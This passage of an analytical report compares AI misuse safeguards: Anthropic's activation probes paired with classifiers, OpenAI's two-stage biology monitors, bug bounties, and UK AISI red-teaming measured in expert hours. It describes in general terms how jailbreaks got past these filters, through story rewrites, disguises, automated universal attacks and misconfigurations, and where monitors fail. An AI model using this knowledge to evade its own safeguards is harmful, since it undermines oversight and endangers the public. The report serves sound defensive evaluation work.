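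The probe adds little computation because the protected model already computes the activations to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for every activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

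A probe this simple can easily react to a single odd token. In training, the engineers therefore averaged its logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

One high value in a window of 16 tokens has little effect on the average, but a harmful passage raises many values in a row. Shorter and longer windows both gave worse results. For live use, the engineers replaced the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens instead of 16.

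The other difficulty is that each training example has one label for the entire exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. That exchange is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If every token counts equally in training, the shared paragraph appears once under each label, and the probe learns to score it at about 50%, which is much too high for an ordinary opening.

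To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each position its own weight in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

L = Σ u_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where u_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from the label. The weights u_t sum to 1, and positions with high logits get most of the total. The constant τ, which the engineers set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are.

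For example, suppose an exchange has only two positions, and the probe gives the opening a logit of −4 and the continuation a logit of +2. The opening then gets 0.25% of the weight and the continuation 99.75%.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.14 |
| Harmless | 1.07 | 2.12 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe correctly scored the opening as harmless and the continuation as dangerous. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the opening, while the new weights hardly penalise it. If the exchange is harmless, the +2 was a false alarm, and the new weights double the penalty, which suits a filter that ends the answer after one false alarm.

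Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most. They also did better than the running-maximum method that Anthropic had used to train its first output classifier. The probe worked best when it used the activations from every layer. In that setup, about 1.4% of the attacks in the researchers' test succeeded.

### Why the probe and the text classifier work better together

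The test used about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, all from people whose attempts were not used to train the classifiers. The probe stopped more attacks than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as many as the second-stage classifier. It also flagged more legitimate scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

Averaging the probe's logit with the second-stage classifier's gave the best result and stopped many more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped much less. To find out why, the researchers compared how each classifier's scores ranked the attacks, and found that the two text classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the text classifier. A disguise that gets past one text classifier will often get past another with similar training. The probe relies on different information,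 so it may still score the attack high enough to lift the average above the threshold.

Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal activations. Google's tests of probes for detecting cyberattacks only partly support this. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the researchers' chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier, missed 8.7%. But when another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. These figures suggest that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that probes make fewer.

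Google also combined a probe with a language model. Google's system relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, whereas Anthropic's also runs a second check when the score is very high. Only the requests with scores in between, about 8% of the total, go to Google's language model. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in the error rates was large.

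Long inputs are a known weakness of probes. Google's researchers trained linear probes on short texts and tested them on inputs hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful passage barely changed the average. A probe that took the highest value of a running average missed only 1.7%, but it wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs. Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but its different training method might avoid this problem. Its test on the 7,000 exchanges can't show whether it does, because every exchange was cut to at most 20,000 tokens.

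Later work has moved beyond purely linear probes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one token to the next, on the activations of a model working as an agent. It detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Running the probe required one additional graphics processor and reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%. But the researchers allowed both monitors to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, and the comparison might look different at Anthropic's far stricter thresholds.

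### The finished system

The final version has two stages. The probe reads every exchange while the model is writing, and if its score passes a threshold, the system calls on a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's evidence that the exchange is harmless narrowly outweighs the probe's evidence that it is harmful. At a classifier logit of −2, the result would be +0.2. In the earlier cascade, by contrast, the second stage alone decided the outcome once the first had escalated an exchange.

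Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, the research version of early 2025, which had a measured rate of 0.38%. The version with separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues started from refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop from that system is about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore came before the three changes, and adding the probe may have made false alarms slightly more common. The differences are small, and Anthropic measured the rates at different times and on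 traffic to different models.

The savings in computing are much clearer. The final system uses about one-eighth as much computing as the first cascade and one twenty-ninth as much as the separate classifiers. The paper's headline figure, a fortyfold reduction, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Anthropic also says that the new system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. However, the older figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a filter of the same size adds a smaller percentage to a larger model.

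### Comparing the four systems

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Cascade of two text classifiers | Probe and text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model in the bounty | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
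| Attempts by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |

The number of attempts varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues compare discovery rates instead of totals. They counted only attempts by people who had more than 5% of their requests blocked, to exclude those who joined the bounty for free access to Claude. The final system has the lowest rate, but this is very weak evidence of an improvement over the cascade. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the cascade's rate they would have found between one and two.

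Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, compared with more than 3,000 in Anthropic's first private bounty. They averaged 114 attempts an hour, nearly two a minute. An "attempt" is therefore a single message rather than a fully developed attack, and many of the 198,000 were probably small variations on one another. The rate also depends on how testers work, because one who sends a thousand quick variations adds far more to the total than one who thinks for an hour and sends five.

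For the campaigns against the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones and their grading rubrics for practice. It raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, with a bonus for each answer at least 75% as detailed as an unguarded model's. These changes should have made finding a good jailbreak easier and more rewarding, so the rates may understate how well the later systems held up.

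Other changes could have lowered the rates without any improvement in the filters. Anthropic cut the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on fewer than all eight questions, so testers had less reason to submit them. It also stopped deducting requests from a limited credit, which may have encouraged people to send more. The new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones. The published counts are not enough to separate these effects. The fall from 18.7 to 8.8 came before the new rules, so it is the more reliable part of the trend, although it is based on only two discoveries in the exchange classifier.

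The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Anthropic nevertheless announced that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, by which it meant a method that works on all eight questions. The method the tester found did not. But Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak at the start of their paper as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. An attack that answers at least six out of eight would seem to meet that definition, so the final system has either zero or one universal jailbreak, depending on which of Anthropic's two definitions is used.

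The paper reports no attacks on the final system by experts outside the bounty. This is the most important gap in the comparison, since such experts found the universal jailbreaks against the cascade. The researchers recommend regular human red-teaming because a developer who relies on automated tests can end up with a filter that does well only on those tests.

### Use against cyberattacks

Anthropic has since used the same design against cyberattacks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a probe screens all traffic to the model and escalates suspicious exchanges to a text classifier. The two scores together determine whether an exchange is blocked.

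Because the subject had changed, the engineers needed different training data. They collected examples of forbidden cyber requests and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most, then added attacks from several rounds of automated red-teaming. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because they expected large-scale abuse to take that form.

The probe makes it harder to apply test results from one model to another. For a public bounty, Anthropic put nearly the same safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. It could reuse the text classifier unchanged, but it had to train a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations. The company lists this difference among its reasons for caution about the bounty's results.

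## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitors

OpenAI also puts a fast classifier in front of a slower one, but its first stage has a simpler job than Anthropic's. It decides whether a text is about biology, and a second model then judges whether the text is dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an early description of this design. A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users, was the first product for which OpenAI switched on its strongest biology safeguards. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still had the same two stages.

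### A topic first, then a policy

The first stage screens every user message, call the agent makes to an outside tool, and final answer. When it finds biology, it passes the text to a reasoning model, which works through the problem in writing before sorting the text into a category set by a written policy. "Biological weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as disguising an order for synthetic DNA so that the manufacturer's checks miss it. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or releasing a biological agent that can reproduce, which vaccine developers may also need. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not let anyone start laboratory work. Ordinary users should get only this last kind of help.

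A topic detector doesn't have to recognize attacks. It sends a student's question about viruses and a terrorist's to the same second stage, so a new way of disguising bad intentions doesn't help an attacker get past it. The attacker would have to hide that the request, the tool calls and the answer are about biology at all. Codes might do that, but Anthropic found that heavy disguises tend to make a model's answers worse.

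However, the first stage does not separate harmful biology from harmless biology, so the slower model has to read even homework questions about cells. Unlike in Anthropic's final system, no other score can correct the slower model's classification. A topic detector also misses dangerous requests on subjects it was not built for. By GPT-5.6, the first stage covered cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry.

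OpenAI added an attack detector in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The detector runs on Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and reads their internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reads it. The answer then either continues or stops, so a false alarm only delays it briefly. OpenAI uses the detector for higher-risk cases. It also gave Sol and Terra a second topic classifier, which reads activations, and either topic classifier can send a text to the reasoning model.

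### Results on fixed prompts

OpenAI reports the recall and precision of its monitors. Recall is the share a classifier flags of the texts it should flag, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. All the results in the table come from fixed prompts, not adaptive attacks. The last two rows come from BioTIER, a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of whether a model refuses high-risk biology requests and answers harmless ones. The results are in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

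| Model | Part tested | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | First stage | A sample resembling real traffic | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | Second stage | Jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, and borderline questions | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | Both stages together | Borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples | Recall 94.8% |
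| GPT-5.6 Sol | All safeguards | BioTIER | Refused 66.2% of high-risk requests, answered 99% of harmless ones |
| GPT-6 Astra | All safeguards | BioTIER | Refused 82.9% of high-risk requests, answered 95.3% of harmless ones |

GPT-5 shares its rows with ChatGPT agent because OpenAI used the same monitors for both and reprinted the results without testing them again.

The first stage sends the reasoning model 1.3 times as much text as there is biology in the traffic (its 96.0% recall divided by its 73.7% precision). If biology made up 3% of the traffic, an invented share, the reasoning model would have to read 3.9% of all traffic. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% in its trial on real conversations. A filter that looks for a whole topic therefore need not trigger more second checks than one that looks for attacks, as long as the topic is a small part of what people ask about.

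OpenAI tested the second stage on a harder set of texts, which biology experts had labelled by hand. For every 100 dangerous texts in this test, it caught about 84 and also flagged about 46 acceptable ones. It would probably catch a larger share of undisguised dangerous requests. The recall of the whole system can't be calculated by multiplying the recall of the two stages, which gives 80%, because OpenAI measured them on different texts.

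The 94.8% for GPT-5.6 does not show an improvement over 2025 either. It covers both stages on a new set of examples, and OpenAI does not report precision, so the monitors may have caught more simply by blocking more prompts overall. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. It also reports 93.5% recall, which it calls an early result, on prompts that red-teamers wrote for six new tasks about novel biological threats.

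OpenAI reports that its monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 87.7% of dangerous requests and 89.7% of dangerous answers. Presumably the overall figure counts an exchange as caught if the monitors flag either part. If the misses were independent, only 1.3% of dangerous exchanges would get past both checks. The actual share was 5.2%, four times higher, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same exchanges.

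GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of dangerous content in OpenAI's test, while Sol refused only 66% of high-risk requests in SecureBio's. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two organisations used different standards. OpenAI measures its monitors against its own policy, so answering a question that the policy permits does not count as a miss. SecureBio decided for itself what a model should refuse. It reports that the best models refuse over 90% of its high-risk prompts, but also that the answers it counts as failures vary considerably in how dangerous they are. GPT-6 Astra came closer to meeting SecureBio's standard, but the share of harmless requests it failed to answer rose from 1% to nearly 5%.

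### Testing the model without its monitors

Some of OpenAI's published results test the model's own refusals without the monitors. In one such test, AI attackers wrote prompts optimised to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 refused 12.1% of the prompts about severe biological harm, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. The low scores are partly due to that optimisation, but GPT-5.6 would still have depended almost entirely on its monitors against prompts like these.

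OpenAI fixed a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the model with requests for help evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after it got access, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so SecureBio would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals if it had tested only the complete product.

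### People attacking the system

OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack a version of ChatGPT agent with early monitors. They made 179 submissions, including 25 complaints that the agent had refused something harmless. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the weakness before release or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

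FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the same product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. It warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that part might defeat the whole system. It still judged the agent more resistant to biology jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which could read the monitor's reasoning and the policy text, found seven universal attacks over four rounds. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest when it published the card.

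OpenAI hired 19 biologists to attack GPT-5 through its API, the interface for software developers. They spent about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific enough to be of practical use for a weapon, and said its output monitor would have blocked those.

A larger group attacked GPT-5 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks, an attack success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The output monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors.

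The monitor's perfect score may not come from a test against live attackers, because "would have blocked" suggests that OpenAI ran the monitor on the answers afterwards. If so, the attackers could adapt to the model's responses but not to the monitor.

Two groups looked for ways past all the layers. In 80 hours, FAR.AI found a possible attack on the whole system, but it made the model's answers much worse. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals without making it less capable, and OpenAI's monitor caught the results of all but one. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the system card. OpenAI also said that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. As with Anthropic's filters, flags and bans help less against someone who gets a working jailbreak from someone else.

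The later cards contain less about attacks on the biology monitors. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for over a month, with access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found, but it doesn't say how much they found. The universal jailbreaks it describes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests were for cyberattacks. The institute succeeded in every round of those tests, often within hours (a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had taken it six hours). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak serious enough to meet its criteria. It says it judged the severity of cyberattack jailbreaks using a benchmark of working exploits, but it describes no equivalent for biology.

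OpenAI also measured how much ChatGPT agent helped people without a background in biology answer questions about making biological weapons. Participants took two one-hour quizzes, one with the agent and one with only a search engine and other ordinary resources. On one subject, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other they were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. OpenAI also cited the result as evidence that users could not assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces over many sessions, but a one-hour quiz provides little evidence for that claim.

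### The biology bounty

OpenAI launched a biology bug bounty alongside ChatGPT agent. Researchers could join by invitation or application, and they had to get through a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy. OpenAI wanted to find out whether the deployed product had a universal jailbreak and, if so, to fix the weakness quickly. The description of the bounty in OpenAI's card leaves out the number of questions, the prize and the confidentiality rules. It also gives no results, because the card was published as the programme was starting.

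A bounty whose results stay private can improve the filter, but outsiders learn very little from it. They can't know whether all the participants failed, whether one succeeded and OpenAI fixed the weakness, or whether hardly anyone tried. The number of hours participants spent matters most if nobody succeeded. The biologists who attacked GPT-5 found one practically useful answer for every 127 hours of work. At that rate, attackers would find nothing in 50 hours about two times in three, but in 500 hours only about one time in fifty. If someone did succeed, outsiders would also need to know how many steps the jailbreak completed and whether anyone attacked the fixed system again.

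### Reviewing and banning accounts

OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, so the company would have time to act on an account even after the filters let a dangerous answer through. Automated systems look for suspicious accounts, and reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, can ban them. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under other names, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

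To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of its red-teamers' traffic through it. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for human review, and the reviewers banned them all. Red-teamers are easy to notice, though, because they attack repeatedly. On Gray Swan's platform, the system blocked participants once every four messages on average. A patient attacker with a working jailbreak might trigger few blocks or none, and the two-day test did not cover that case.

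Bans are harder to apply in the API, where one customer's account may serve thousands of people. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a field called safety_identifier, which customers use to identify the user who sent each request. OpenAI can then ban one person without cutting off the whole service. It may also withhold answers to a flagged user until the monitor has scanned them in full. Some business customers have agreements that OpenAI will not store the model's answers. OpenAI still screens these answers as the model produces them, but reviewers cannot read them later.

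By 2026 OpenAI had added measures milder than a ban. It may watch an account more closely, apply stricter filters, limit the account's access to advanced biology or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when OpenAI turns on a more cautious setting for high-risk situations. These measures suit the evidence better than an immediate ban, since about a third of the second stage's flags in the 2025 test were wrong. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" for subjects where the same request can be legitimate or harmful.

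### Trusted access for researchers

Some biologists need the help that OpenAI's policy withholds from ordinary users, so the company offers approved organisations a less restricted version of its models under a programme now called Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved users can get detailed answers to high-risk dual-use questions, but the monitors still run and block help with weapons.

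The programme lets a developer block fewer legitimate requests while keeping a strict filter for everyone else. Suppose a service gets 10,000 high-risk dual-use requests a day, 9,990 of them legitimate and ten from people who mean harm, and its filter blocks them all. If the organisations behind 9,000 of the legitimate requests then join the programme, the filter blocks only 990 legitimate requests and still stops the same ten harmful ones. Without such a programme, the developer could help the researchers only by loosening the filter for everybody, including the people who mean harm.

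This works only if the approved organisations are careful. Someone who stole a researcher's login, or a researcher with bad intentions, would face weaker filters than other users. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the agent's safety would depend partly on the participants' own controls, but considered the risk minimal because of its vetting. The programme is for organisations, so a legitimate biologist who works alone probably has to use the strict version. OpenAI's equivalent programme for cybersecurity accepts individuals who verify their identity.

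## The UK AI Security Institute's repeated tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent and tests the safeguards of Anthropic and other developers. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, so it also measures how long its experts need to find one. In 2026 it defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours and made partial progress against Claude Fable 5's in a few days.

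### Access that bounty participants do not get

AISI's specialists in AI security and biology attack a developer's filters over several rounds, working with its engineers. People in a bug bounty usually attack from outside, see whether the filter blocked them, and may never learn what the developer changed after their report. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI would strengthen a prototype after an attack, and AISI would attack the new version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

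OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitors. It also turned off some protections, including account bans, so that AISI could test the others separately. This saved a lot of time, because testers could learn from a monitor's reasoning why an attempt had failed, and from the models with fewer guardrails what a complete answer would have contained. Real attackers have none of this access, as OpenAI points out, so some of the weaknesses AISI found would have been much harder for them to reach.

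Anthropic gave similar access to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The testers received details of the design, a record of known weaknesses, and specific forbidden requests with the grading criteria. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model first and then try it against progressively stronger defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so they could tell that a change had helped when the score fell from, say, 0.95 to 0.7, whereas a bounty participant learns only that the filter blocked the request. The teams were in touch every day at critical times.

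Some findings led to larger repairs than retraining a classifier on a reported prompt. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the weakness. Anthropic does not name the new design, but the weakness resembles the one its engineers later built the exchange classifier to fix. In OpenAI's product, AISI found configuration errors that let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation, and a better classifier can't correct such errors if the product never sends it the text.

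These arrangements are voluntary, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings.

Even less is public about CAISI's tests of filters. Anthropic does not say which weaknesses CAISI found and which AISI found, or how long either of them took. CAISI's published work with OpenAI was about protecting users from attackers, so it provides little evidence about the filters that stop users from misusing the model. In July 2025, CAISI found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, they would have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where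 the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI published in July 2026 measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not its safeguards. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic said it would work more closely with the US government on testing before release.

### Measuring a filter in expert hours

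AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards, because a publicly known attack worked on them. Breaking the second system's took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. A pass-or-fail test for universal jailbreaks would have given both systems the same result.

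Developers can use the time needed to find a jailbreak to estimate how much skill and patience an attacker needs. If the search takes seven hours, people who give up after an hour will fail, and the developer has longer to notice those who continue. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also argues that delay is valuable because other developers will eventually be able to build equally capable models at low cost, some without good safeguards, and governments and companies can use the time before then to prepare.

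Davies gave two further comparisons in his talk, and the table shows all three. AISI does not name the systems, so outsiders cannot match the times to particular companies.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both attacked on biology | 10 minutes (earlier system) | over 7 hours (later system) |
| Recent systems from different developers, attacked on biology | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
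| One system, attacked on different subjects | about 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | about 5 hours (biology) |

The last row matters most in practice to anyone reading a single headline figure. The same model was about 30 times as hard to break on biology as on other subjects, a difference nearly as large as that between the two systems in the first row. Even within one subject, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

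AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. In data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a model's capability, measured by its score on the GPQA science test, explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can also be harder to protect, because it may understand a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot read.

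Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes and the seven hours were spent on different kinds of work, since the first expert reused an attack and the second had to create one. The comparison also records whether the models complied, but AISI warns that compliance does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

Luck also affects the comparison, because AISI gives only one time for each system. If the time needed to find a jailbreak followed an exponential distribution, as the wait for an atom to decay does, a 40-fold difference between two searches would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true difference anywhere from almost none to more than a thousandfold. Search times may vary less than that, but the figure of 40 is much less certain than it looks.

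Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team built more sophisticated attacks. A filter that takes five hours to break in two successive years may therefore have become stronger. Automated attacks might also take very few expert hours but a great deal of computing power. OpenAI, for example, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models. The time taken to break a filter is therefore most useful when reported with the access, tools and computing power that the testers had.

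### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

AISI had not announced a second edition of its report by the end of October 2026, so the later results come mostly from developers' system cards. These results concern cyberattacks and should not be read as a continuation of the earlier times for biology.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) presented an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and got past GPT-5's input classifier.

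Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) recorded AISI's six-hour result. The universal jailbreak obtained forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify the final safeguards. Repeated testing is most informative when the last round covers the product people will use. That round was missing here, as it had been when OpenAI published the card for ChatGPT agent.

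OpenAI reports that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing. This shows the repairs worked against known attacks, but not how long an expert would need to find a new one. AISI's quick successes against GPT-5.6 suggest that the repairs did not add much time to developing new attacks.

AISI received the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to tasks in which the model works as an agent, where it sometimes got the model through several harmful steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task.

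These tests do not show that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5, whose jailbreak worked in agent tasks after six hours. AISI warned against such comparisons in the statement that Anthropic printed in its system card. The results were interim, the testing time was short, and AISI was still adapting its methods to long agent tasks. The GPT-5.5 result also rests on requests that OpenAI chose, whereas AISI's testing of Fable 5 was open-ended.

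The system cards do not establish that AISI's automated attack led to either result, although CNAS lists both as examples of a new era in which that attack has made jailbreaks easier to find. OpenAI attributes the GPT-5.5 jailbreak to expert red-teaming, and AISI says only that it used both manual and automated methods on Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic asked to test the safeguards, spent about five days applying the February method to a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. AISI reported a similar pattern, with safeguards much easier to bypass on single questions than on long tasks.

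### Why Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak

In the same system card, Anthropic said that its public bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks by 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's release. Participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. This at first seems hard to reconcile with AISI's success within a few hours.

Most of the difference comes from the definition of a universal jailbreak. For cyberattacks, Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. In its tests, the model had to carry out tasks such as exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system, not just answer questions about them. A jailbreak that got good answers to every question but never completed a task would therefore not count as universal. In its Trends Report, AISI calls an attack universal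 if it works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 might meet that definition, although AISI called it only "a jailbreak" in its statement to Anthropic. CNAS rates a jailbreak's universality separately from its depth (whether it works for one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task).

The bounty also differed from AISI's tests in its attackers and its target. Participants in the public part attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not use the programming interface needed for heavily automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. Some may also have got answers to single questions like those AISI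 asked, but the bounty did not reward that.

The dates explain much less. Anthropic counted the bounty's results on 5 June and published AISI's findings on 9 June, and neither included a jailbreak that reliably completed long tasks. But AISI was still testing and trying to adapt its attack to those tasks. The statement about the bounty was therefore accurate by Anthropic's definition, but it did not establish that Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak.

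Anthropic also wrote that it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. During the period AISI reported, the filters met this expectation for complete tasks but not for single questions.

For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is yet another standard. A universal jailbreak might fall short of critical severity if the help it unlocked was not very dangerous, so the two statements don't show whether the filters improved.

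### The flags an attacker leaves behind

An expert who spends hours trying to get past a filter fails many times before succeeding, and each failure can leave a flag in the developer's records. Davies and colleagues found that their automated attack was hard to stop in any single exchange but set off many flags while it was being refined. They concluded that defenders need to check requests in batches as well as one at a time.

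AISI reached a similar view of OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025. By the end of those tests, it needed sophisticated techniques and many flagged requests to find a universal attack on the full system. OpenAI had switched off account bans, so AISI could keep testing despite the flags. Its attack times therefore measure the filters without the account checks, and a real attacker would probably have needed more time or more accounts.

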